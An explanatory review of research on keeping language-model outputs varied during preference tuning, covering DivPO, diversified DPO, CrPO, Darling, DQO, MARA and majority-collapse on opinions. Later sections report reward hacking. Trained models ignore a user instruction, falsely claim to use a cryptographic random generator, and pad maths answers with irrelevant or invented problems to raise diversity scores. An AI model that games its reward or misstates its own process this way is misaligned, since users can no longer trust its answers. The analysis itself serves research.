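| A lighthouse keeper sues the fog | 5.5 | 5 |
| The haunting was all a dream | 3.0 | 2 |
| Half-sentences about a door | 1.0 | 6 |

Ordinary DPO chooses the widow story and rejects the half-sentences story. The scores span 8 points, so at ρ = 30% the top group contains every story within 2.4 points of the best, and the bottom group every story within 2.4 points of the worst. DivPO therefore chooses the boiler story and rejects the dream story. At ρ = 10% it chooses the diary story and rejects the half-sentences story. At ρ = 50% it chooses the lighthouse keeper story, which scores just above the midpoint between the best and the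 worst.

The score limit keeps a preference for rarity from rewarding nonsense. DivPO can never choose the half-sentences, even though they are the rarest answer. But at ρ = 30% it doesn't reject them either, so the model gets less training against unusual mistakes.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to decide which answers are rare. The simplest uses the model's own probability for each answer. If that probability always comes from the starting model, the method acts like a grader with a negative α. They also tried an online version, which samples new answers from the current model at every step, so the preference adjusts as what the model tends to write changes. Another criterion is how often an answer's words appear across the pool, and the last has a language model pick the most and least unusual answers.

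### Personas, keywords and stories

All the experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had already tuned. In the first, the model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer scored 1, so DivPO could choose between them purely by rarity. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers.

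| Model | Average variety | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | nearly 100% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The starting chatbot's 24.1% overstates its variety, because fewer than half its answers were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. It produced about 1,400 different first names, compared with about 2,300 for the ordinary DPO model and about 4,900 for offline DivPO. Online DPO did narrow the output, to about 1,200 names from more than twice as many valid answers as the starting chatbot gave. The 45.6% improvement that the paper reports for personas matches the percentage-point gap between online DivPO and online DPO, but online DivPO's variety was more than six times as high.

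In the second experiment, each model listed five words that could be used in a story with a given title, 16 times per title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists contained an average of 54.3 different words per title, compared with 31.1 for DPO and 47.8 for the starting chatbot. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists, while the DivPO model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared in five.

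Lanchantin and colleagues describe the loss in quality relative to DPO as a 6.4% lower score from a reward model, which understates the loss. When the same reward model compared each answer with the starting chatbot's, DPO won 83.5% of the time and DivPO 67.7%. At ρ = 50%, DivPO used 72.1 different words per title but won only 39.7% of the time, so its lists had become worse than the starting chatbot's. This reward model had also scored the answers used for training, so it wasn't an independent measure of quality.

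The paper's reported "74.6% increase in story diversity" comes from the five-word lists, not from whole stories. The researchers produced the stories by giving each list to the original chatbot and asking for one paragraph that used the words. A set of 16 stories contained 814 different words when the lists came from DivPO at ρ = 30%, 708 when they came from DPO and 766 when they came from the original chatbot. DivPO's total was 15% higher than DPO's and 6% higher than the original chatbot's, but its quality score was slightly lower than both.

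Counting different words measures lexical diversity, and the Olmo 3 stories showed that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. The sample stories, all titled "The City of Lost Sounds", suggest something similar. The DivPO versions use rarer words, including "echoicism" and "luminesce interventions", but nearly all the samples from both methods describe a city full of echoes and forgotten melodies. Lanchantin and colleagues used only automatic scores, so they did not test whether readers would find the stories more varied.

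### Giving unusual stories more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used stories written by people instead of a model's own output. The training set had about 421,000 stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, where many users write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. In each pair, the story with more upvotes was the chosen one and the other was the rejected one. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, because a good story that few people see gets few votes.

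Their method, diversified DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the chosen story's average embedding distance from all the other stories for that prompt. Within each prompt, the researchers rescaled the distances so that the smallest became 0 and the total equalled the number of stories. For example, if four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The model learns nothing from pairs in which the most typical story is chosen, and four times as much when the most unusual story is chosen as when either middle one is.

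The weights don't change which story in a pair is preferred, so an unusual story that readers disliked is still rejected. The method also measures rarity against what other people wrote, whereas DivPO measures it against what the model writes. A kind of story that people often write therefore gets little weight, even if the model rarely produces it.

Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the Reddit stories with supervised learning, then applied ordinary or diversified DPO. They also tested ORPO, a related method that trains on pairs without the separate supervised stage. For evaluation, they sampled four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. They measured variety of meaning as the average distance between the four stories' embeddings, and variety of style as the same distance under an embedding model that captures whether texts seem to have the same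 author. They measured quality with a reward model they trained to predict upvotes.

Ordinary DPO raised quality above the supervised model's and kept variety the same or lowered it. The diversified version raised whichever kind of variety its weights were based on, usually with little loss of quality. The best Llama model, which used both kinds of distance, was close to the human stories in variety of meaning, slightly below them in variety of style, and close to the best chatbots in quality score. *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports 23% more variety and a 5% lower quality score, presumably relative to ordinary DPO.

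These scores have two weaknesses. The embedding models that set the training weights also measured the outcome, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy those measures. The reward model was trained only on human stories but scored chatbots' stories higher than human ones, so it may overrate machine prose.

Chung and colleagues also had people compare whole sets of stories, since variety can't be judged from a single story. Five of the paper's authors compared two sets of four stories each, without knowing which model had written which set.

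| Question | Diversified DPO / GPT-4o | Diversified DPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% / 24% | 50% / 34% |
| Which set is more varied? | 100% / 0% | 62% / 26% |

(The remaining answers were "hard to decide".) The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about the effect of the weights, because even the supervised and ordinary DPO models were more varied than the chatbots. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the range of human stories in the training data. The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights, and the difference in variety was statistically significant. But the evaluators often disagreed about variety, with an agreement score of only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference in quality was not significant. The quality question also favours a varied set, because it was about the best of four stories rather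 than the average.

The evaluators read summaries to save time, so they couldn't judge style. The published examples suggest that the diversified model may also have ignored the prompt in some stories. Given "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about a nervous new ruler. The diversified model wrote about a young bear prince, a president with a moral dilemma, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The first two fit the prompt, but the one-sentence summaries of the other two mention nobody like a king. Ignoring the prompt can increase the embedding distance between a model's stories, and so raise their measured variety.

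The method needs several stories per prompt. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, quality fell, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to the level of ordinary DPO but reduced variety somewhat.

They also adapted DivPO to their data and found its output only slightly more varied than ordinary DPO's in most settings, and less varied than their own method's. However, their version selected pairs from a fixed collection of human stories, so it couldn't identify what the model itself writes too often, as DivPO normally does.

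### Creativity ratings, with extra weight for surprise

Graders aren't asked to value originality in either method. The upvotes may reflect some taste for it, but the preference for rarity comes from a formula. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the argument about bored graders. The researchers collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 kinds of creativity test, such as inventing new uses for an object, and at least two people had rated each response for creativity. They used these ratings to build about 42,000 English preference pairs, in which the chosen response was the one rated more creative.

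They then extended Chung and colleagues' weights. In their method, CrPO, the weight on a pair is

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

where each score describes the chosen response and the λs set how much each one counts. Diversity is again the average distance from other responses to the prompt. Surprise is how unlikely the response is under another company's chatbot, Google's Gemma 2, which makes it close to a preference for atypical text. Novelty compares how far apart a response's words are in meaning with the usual figure for that prompt. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, a response with an unusually narrow vocabulary can also count as novel. A reward model supplies the quality score.

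CrPO uses novelty and surprise scores to set how strongly the model learns from each preference pair, and human creativity ratings to determine which response is preferred. Song's (2026) survey in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes the method less precisely, as explicitly rewarding novelty and surprise.

Ordinary DPO on the creativity ratings, without any of these weights, was enough to beat the existing chatbots on the automatic measures. This suggests that ratings of single answers can increase variety when graders look for creativity. Imitation of human writing may also have contributed, because the model had already learned from 5,275 human responses in a supervised stage and the preference pairs were human-written too. But imitation alone probably doesn't account for the improvement, since the supervised model didn't stand out in novelty, diversity or surprise.

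Most CrPO models did even better. Each weight mainly improved the measure it was based on, and adding the quality score reduced that improvement. The models also did well on NoveltyBench. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) explains that in this test a classifier sorts ten answers to the same prompt into groups of equivalent ones, and the score is the number of groups. This is better evidence of variety than the researchers' own scores, because they didn't use NoveltyBench to set the training weights. But the supervised model scored higher on quality in that test.

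The human evaluation can't show whether the output became more varied, because raters compared just one response from a CrPO model with one from another model at a time. They picked the more creative response, without knowing that machines had written both. The 320 comparisons covered 20 pairs of models, or about 16 per pair, and all used the same sentence-completion task. The version with weights for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline.

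Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that CrPO models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. The dataset includes tests of "malevolent creativity", so some of this could come from the examples rather than the weights.

### More varied than what?

The table compares the results with each possible starting point.

| Method | Ordinary DPO | Supervised model | Tuned chatbot | Base model |
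|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO, five-word lists at ρ = 30% | 75% more words | 138% more words | 14% more words | Unknown |
| Chung and colleagues, best Llama model | More varied | Probably more varied | More varied | Unknown |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues, most versions | More varied | More varied | More varied | Unknown |

None of the three papers shows that tuning raised variety above the level of a base model. The wording can hide this. Ismayilzada and colleagues call Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct their "base model", and Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes do the same, but Meta had already put that model through preference tuning. An improvement over it may only recover part of an earlier loss. For example, a 14% gain would raise the final Olmo 3 Instruct model's Vendi score for stories in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* only from 2.6 to 3.0, still far below the base model's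 6.9. (That study used other models and measured meaning instead of words, so this only illustrates the scale.)

Chung and colleagues are in a better position because they started from real base models, but they didn't measure how varied those models' stories were. They compared their tuned models with human authors instead. For a writer who wants several story ideas, matching the range of human authors is arguably a more useful goal than matching that of a base model, since some of a base model's range is nonsense. But matching human authors wouldn't show that tuning made the model more varied than it was at the start.

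Another option is to change the base model. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a base model's pretraining on creative texts chosen for their range of styles, then applies reinforcement learning. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

### Emotional arcs and openings

Stories can differ in setting and vocabulary and still follow the same pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, looks at emotional arcs, such as a shift from fear to relief, and types of opening, such as a line of dialogue or a description of a place. The paper reports that both still converge after training designed to preserve variety. It tentatively attributes this to implicit signals in the preference data, which training picks up and amplifies.

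*Narrative Flattening* (2026) also finds that ordinary tuning reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. It tracks one family of models from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The explanation fits the mathematics of DPO. Suppose readers prefer a hopeful story to an equally good bleak one 60% of the time. This corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At β = 0.1, which Lanchantin et al. and Chung et al. both used, the optimal tuned model multiplies the ratio of hopeful to bleak stories by exp(4.05), or nearly 60. If the model started with equal numbers of each, about 98% of its stories would be hopeful after tuning.

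Weighting by rarity does not correct this if hopeful and bleak winners are equally far from the other stories in embedding space. If the bleak winners are further away and get twice the weight, the balance shifts from 60–40 in favor of hopeful stories to 80–60 in favor of bleak ones, and at the optimum only about 5% of stories are hopeful. A weight of 1.5 would keep the two equally common, but the method isn't designed to produce that weight. Real training doesn't reach these extremes, and a bleak story may be unusual for one prompt and ordinary for another. Even so, a weight based on overall distance is a crude way to correct a preference for one arc.

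The measures in the earlier experiments could easily have missed this. Word counts ignore the order of events, and embedding distance may respond more to a story's subject than to how its mood changes. Chung and colleagues' evaluators might have noticed similar arcs in the summaries, but not similar opening lines. In Lanchantin and colleagues' sample stories, two of the four DivPO versions begin by telling the reader that "the air was alive with" something, as does one of the four DPO versions. (The original chatbot wrote all of these from the keyword lists, so DivPO had little chance to change how they begin.)

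The objection makes the gains less significant but doesn't eliminate them. A bear prince and a troubled president are different story ideas even if both stories end in hope, and someone looking for ideas would benefit from having both. The arcs may also converge less than they would under ordinary DPO. To measure how much of the gain remains, someone would have to compare the range of arcs and openings in the base model, an ordinary DPO model and a diversified one, all trained on the same stories.

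## Reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers

The DPO methods mostly weight or select answers collected before training. In reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers, so the reward can change as soon as one kind of answer becomes too common. Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), from Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), uses this. An ordinary reward model still scores quality, and it doesn't have to give unusual writing higher scores, because the preference for variety comes from comparing several answers to the same prompt.

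### How Darling scores eight jokes

Darling builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. Darling mainly changes the reward:

1. The model writes eight answers to one prompt.
2. A trained classifier compares the answers in pairs and groups those that mean the same.
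3. Each answer gets a distinctness score, which is the share of the other seven answers that mean something different.
4. Darling multiplies this score by the reward model's quality score.
5. GRPO updates the model using the products as rewards.

Suppose five of the eight answers are wordings of the noodle joke. The others are the bulldozer joke, a feeble joke and a string of random words. Each noodle joke differs from three of the other seven answers, so its distinctness is 3/7, or 0.43. The other three answers each have a distinctness of 1. The quality scores below are invented, and the last three columns show how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average.

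| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | Quality only | Quality × distinctness | Quality + distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle joke (five times) | 0.6 | 0.43 | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Bulldozer joke | 0.7 | 1 | +0.19 | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| Feeble joke | 0.3 | 1 | −0.21 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Random words | 0.1 | 1 | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

Training on quality alone makes the noodle joke more common, even though it already fills most of the group. Darling multiplies quality by distinctness, which gives the bulldozer joke nearly all the encouragement. The random words get the highest possible distinctness score, 1, but their quality score is 0.1, so the product is only 0.1 and the model learns to avoid them. Adding the two scores instead would discourage the random words less than the noodle joke.

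If the model tells a joke with probability p, another sampled answer differs from it with probability 1 − p, so the joke's expected reward is its quality times 1 − p. Without a KL penalty or classifier errors, training should settle where this product is the same for every joke still in use. Two equally good jokes end up at 50% each. Once ten equally good jokes have 10% each, an eleventh becomes more common only if it is more than 90% as good. Weaker jokes survive more easily when rewards are divided by an answer's share of the group, as Sinha and colleagues do, because a joke that is half as good as another always appears half as often.

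### More varied than the starting chatbot

Li and colleagues trained two chatbots that Meta had already tuned, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 10,000 real user requests. They compared Darling with plain GRPO and, for the smaller model, with DivPO. They also tested a method by He and colleagues that gives less likely answers a higher reward.

The variety scores below are the average number of different answers on NoveltyBench. The win rates, corrected for length, show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

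| Method | Variety, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Variety, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| Higher reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling's answers were more varied than the starting chatbot's at both model sizes, though only slightly at the smaller one. The judge also rated them better. On a creative-writing test that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged, the smaller Darling model beat the other versions by a wide margin and did especially well on originality and avoiding clichés.

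Some of this improvement comes from Darling leaving out a step in GRPO rather than from comparing answers. GRPO normally divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When eight answers score almost the same, this turns tiny differences, which may only be noise in the reward model, into large updates. When Li and colleagues put the division back, the smaller model's variety fell to 3.35, well below the starting chatbot's and slightly below the score for rewarding unlikely answers. If the method that rewards unlikely answers kept the division, as plain GRPO did, the two rewards may preserve variety about equally well.

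Removing the division from plain GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%, which accounts for more than half of Darling's lead in quality. It raised variety only to 2.28, so the distinctness score was still essential for increasing variety.

The variety score also isn't fully independent of the training, because Darling's classifier and NoveltyBench's classifier learned from the same human judgements and probably make some of the same mistakes. As with DivPO, the researchers didn't compare the results with the base versions of the Llama chatbots.

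The competition maths experiments started from base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. A second classifier judged whether two solutions used the same strategy. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, averaged over four tests.

| Model | Base | GRPO | Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

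Li and colleagues treat this as a measure of variety, but it also rises when a model gets better at maths. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.5% to 2% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 47% to 92%, even if every correct solution uses the same strategy. The smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 15% to 27%. The comparison with GRPO suggests that rewarding different strategies helped the models find more solutions, but it doesn't show that their solutions became more varied than the base models'.

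### Measuring the volume of a set

A classifier that only decides whether two answers are the same can't tell a small difference in meaning from a large one. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), which measures how much the answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1. DQO puts the similarities between all the answers in a table and takes its determinant, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span.

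For two vectors with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so exact copies score 0. Two wordings of the noodle joke with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, because their vectors point in nearly the same direction and span little area. The noodle joke and the bulldozer joke, with a similarity of 0.2, score 0.96.

The determinant is more useful with larger sets, where average distance can be misleading. Suppose one set contains two near-copies of one joke and two near-copies of another, with a similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0 between pairs. A second set contains four different jokes, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the others. If distance is one minus similarity, the first set has the higher average distance (0.67 against 0.60), even though it contains only two distinct jokes. The determinant of the similarity matrix is about 0.0004 for the first set and 0.48 for the second.

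| Set | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Two jokes, each told twice | 0.67 | 0.0004 |
| Four different jokes | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Average distance favours the set with only two jokes. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained models to recommend a city and sampled each model 100 times. After GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model rewarded using the determinant recommended 11 different cities, although 45 of its answers were Budapest. The entropy of the three models' answers was 0.2, 1.6 and 2.2 bits, respectively.

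DQO sums the quality scores of a group of answers and adds a weighted logarithm of the determinant. On general instructions, a one-billion-parameter model scored 5.92 for quality with DQO and 5.65 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its share of distinct four-word runs was 0.69 with DQO, compared with 0.64. An entropy bonus raised that share to 0.75 but lowered quality to 4.71.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained with DQO solved 91.2% within ten attempts and the one trained with GRPO solved 87.9%. The reward for unlikely answers from He and colleagues raised the share of distinct four-word runs from GRPO's 0.32 to 0.86. But the model trained with it solved only 80.4% of the problems within ten attempts, so the added variety did not make its answers more useful.

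Chen and colleagues also had people compare sets of four answers to each of 18 prompts. On a scale where 0.5 meant no difference and 1 meant that DQO's set was more varied, the average was 0.66. The study was small, but at least people judged whole sets. All these comparisons are with other trained models, so they don't show whether DQO made any model's answers more varied than they were at the start.

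### Making rare good answers equally likely

MARA, the corrected reward that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, uses their result about when two answers end up equally likely, rather than measuring differences between answers. Its anchor is a good answer that has high probability under the starting model. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus β times the difference between the two answers' starting log-probabilities.

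The four equally good styles from earlier have starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If β is 0.05 and the most common style is the anchor, the rarest style gets an extra reward of 0.05 × log(0.70/0.05), or 0.13. Tuning multiplies its probability relative to the anchor by exp(0.13/0.05), or about 14. The anchor started out 14 times as likely, so the two styles end up equally likely. The other two styles get extra rewards calculated the same way, which brings all four to 25%.

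MARA therefore acts like a grader that gives typicality a weight of −β, but only among good answers. It calculates the right weight for any β, while a human grader would have that weight only by chance.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made language models' answers more varied without lowering their quality, both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without. MARA worked with either direction of the KL divergence. Another approach is to weaken or remove the KL penalty, but *SAGE* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason, warns that this often makes training unstable and can lower accuracy on the first attempt.

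The formula has a drawback for prose, because it makes good texts equally likely, so an idea with more acceptable wordings appears more often. If the noodle joke has 900 acceptable wordings and the bulldozer joke has 100, a model at MARA's optimum produces the noodle joke 90% of the time. Darling's classifier would treat the 900 wordings as one joke.

### Rewarding surprise without comparing answers

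A reward can also favour novelty in a single answer and still change as the model's habits change. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which a small network tries to predict how the next token will change an internal representation of the text. The size of the network's error becomes a bonus, but only when the model chose a token other than the most likely one. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for a turn of phrase shrinks as it becomes familiar.

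Sun and colleagues trained four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, first on examples and then with RLHF, with or without the bonus. These are the results for ten summaries of the same Reddit post by the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters:

| Model | Distinct n-grams | Similarity of meaning | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| RLHF | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
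| RLHF with curiosity | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The bonus recovered about 37% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only 18% of the variety in meaning. On general instructions, three of the four models used more varied wording than their supervised versions. But the supervised versions gave answers that were more varied in meaning for all four models on both tasks.

The researchers also tried an earlier method that rewards answers for differing from other samples in wording and embedding. In four of the eight comparisons, its answers were more similar in meaning than those from ordinary RLHF. So comparing answers doesn't guarantee variety, and the details of the reward matter a good deal. The KL penalty also had a different effect than in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made the answers more varied but somewhat lower in quality.

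### Different words, same answer

Training on any variety score can reward superficial differences between answers. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing Darling's classifier with a count of four-word runs that appear in no other answer. The smaller chatbot's quality hardly changed, but its NoveltyBench score was 3.59, compared with 5.49 for Darling. In maths, the model often switched to another language or added reflections on how hard the problem had been. One answer went on to list what the model had learned and rate the problem's difficulty. These changes produce new four-word runs without a new way to solve the problem.

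The classifier should be harder to fool, but it agreed with people on only 78% of the pairs in a test, though GPT-4o did worse. That test used ordinary answers, not answers from a model trained to score well with the classifier. Such training strongly rewards exploiting the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly judged one noodle joke in the earlier example to be different from everything else, the joke's reward would rise from 0.26 to 0.6.

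Some of the published examples suggest this may be happening. In one, the user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, and asked the model not to explain its choice. The larger starting chatbot answered "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Its choices were more varied, but it also gave a long reason each time, against the user's instruction. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

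When asked to pick a number, the starting chatbot chose 53 every time. The Darling model chose 53 twice and two other numbers once each. Three of its four answers included a claim that it had used a cryptographic random number generator, which is almost certainly false. Training may have encouraged this added text because it leads the classifier to label repeated choices as different, or because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

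### Drifting off the subject

Chen and colleagues found a more blatant case of reward hacking when they trained a model with DQO on GSM8K and rewarded correct final answers. The model solved the problem, which earned the quality reward, and then added irrelevant text, which increased the variety of its answers. In one example, it worked out how many coins Gretchen had and then turned to an unrelated question about powers of five.

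They tried to prevent this by multiplying the variety score by the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The model then produced padding that sounded relevant. After a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it gave the right answer and added a made-up problem about walking Bobby's dog. The padding stopped when a reward model scored the whole answer instead of only the final number.

A reward model may not detect drifting in stories, where it is harder to define. The sample story that Li and colleagues published to illustrate Darling's metaphors is in the third person, although the prompt asked for the first person. One excerpt is weak evidence, but a model that sometimes ignores instructions can more easily produce eight different stories.

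### Where "good enough" begins

All three designs require a choice about how much quality to give up for variety, and a small change in a formula can have a large effect. DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity table before taking the determinant, because otherwise two identical answers would make the determinant zero, which has no logarithm. With this change, a second answer unrelated to the first earns a bonus 0.29 larger than an exact copy would. If DQO added 0.1 instead, the difference would be 1.75.

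Chen and colleagues tried a value of 0.1 on the general instructions. The share of distinct four-word runs rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. When they also halved the weight on variety, the quality score recovered to 6.04.

Darling has a similar weakness, because multiplication only works if bad answers score close to zero. Reward models for prose usually learn from differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every quality score would make no difference to plain GRPO, but in the joke example Darling would then give each noodle joke a reward of 4.5 and the random words 10.1. If the quality scores were negative, an unusual answer would get a lower reward than a common one of the same quality. Maths avoids the problem because a wrong solution scores exactly zero.

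Li and colleagues ran no ablation that shifts the zero point, so their results don't show how much it matters in practice. They did test adding quality and distinctness instead of multiplying them, after putting both on a common scale. This worked nearly as well, with a variety score of 5.23 and a win rate of 53.2%, so multiplication may matter less than the joke example suggests.

MARA requires someone to choose the score above which an answer counts as good. Suppose three stories score 9, 8 and 6 out of 10. If the threshold is 7, MARA makes the first two equally common and does nothing to make the third more common. If the threshold is 5, the mediocre third story becomes as common as the best one.

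## Opinions: training on people who disagree

Surveys can measure how people disagree, which gives opinions a natural target for variety, while for jokes and stories somebody has to decide how much is enough. The argument about bored graders seems to apply to opinions too. Tuned models often give bland, middle-of-the-road opinions, and a grader tired of them might reward an answer that takes a side.

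Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to ban cars from the old centre and 40% don't. A model that always recommends a weekend-only ban offers a compromise that may be nobody's first choice. A model that always recommends a full ban gives the majority view. Both models have an output entropy of zero. A model that recommends the ban in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40% matches the residents' split and has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

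A model could also set out both positions in every answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a separate goal from matching the distribution of people's preferences. The model's answers would hardly vary, but every reader would see both sides, which is probably more useful to someone who asks only once.

### How 60% becomes 99.97%

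Ordinary preference tuning tends towards the majority view even if the reward model is perfect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out by how much. The earlier example of hopeful and bleak stories, where a 60–40 preference became 98%, is one case of their result. If a share p of raters prefer answer y to answer y′, the optimal tuned model satisfies

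π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Tuning therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. For the 60–40 split the odds are 1.5, and at β = 0.05 they become 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model recommends the ban 99.97% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
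|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. At the low end, a majority that leads by only two percentage points can make the model almost never express the minority opinion.

Whether exaggerating the majority's choice is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. A 60–40 split could mean that people hold two opposing views, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks on a whim. The reward model learns the same number in both cases. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human ratings, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. Where it is, exaggerating the majority's choice cancels out mistakes, as a majority vote would, but it does harm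 when the minority actually holds a different view.

### A biased starting model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for when a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper attributes this to the starting model. Even at β = 1, where tuning doesn't exaggerate the raters' odds, it still multiplies those odds by the starting model's.

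In the town example, a model that recommends the ban 90% of the time before training recommends it 93% of the time afterwards. If it starts at 10%, it ends at only 14%, so it still rarely recommends what the majority wants. If it starts at 0% or 100%, no amount of feedback can change it. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same family doesn't remove this bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the target of training remains biased.

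They also looked for such lopsided starting points in practice. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared their probabilities under the starting version of Llama-2-7B. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are the cause, since a longer answer is usually much less probable.

This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. Two long texts can recommend the same thing and still differ enormously in probability, and each opinion can be worded in countless ways. Measuring how often a model's output expresses an opinion requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

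### When the compromise wins

Graders can't choose a compromise when they are offered only two answers. Suppose they can also choose the weekend-only ban. Of 100 residents, 50 rank the full ban first and no ban last, 30 rank no ban first and the full ban last, and 20 rank the weekend-only ban first and split evenly on which of the other two they prefer.

Pooled ratings amount to a Borda count, as in the earlier example of terse and ornate prose, so the weekend ban gets the highest reward. The table compares the residents' first choices with the optimal tuned model's output, assuming that the three answers start out equally likely and that graders compare each pair equally often.

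| Recommendation | Residents' first choice | Tuned model, β = 1 | Tuned model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 50% | 37% | 20% |
| Weekend ban | 20% | 42% | 80% |
| No ban | 30% | 21% | under 0.1% |

So a model can end up with the median opinion even if only a fifth of its graders like that opinion best. The single reward misrepresents their first choices even at β = 1, before any exaggeration, because it can't reflect that most of the support for the weekend ban comes from second choices.

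Now suppose the graders get bored of compromises and mark the weekend ban down so heavily that the model stops recommending it. Between the two remaining answers, the residents split 60–40 for the full ban, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model recommends it 98% of the time. The model now takes a side instead of recommending a compromise, but its answers are even less varied than before.

### Weighting entropy separately

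Xiao and colleagues derived the penalty that would make the tuned model match the reward model's preferences exactly. They required the condition for an optimum to hold for every possible set of preferences and solved the resulting differential equation. The only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which gives the starting model no influence.

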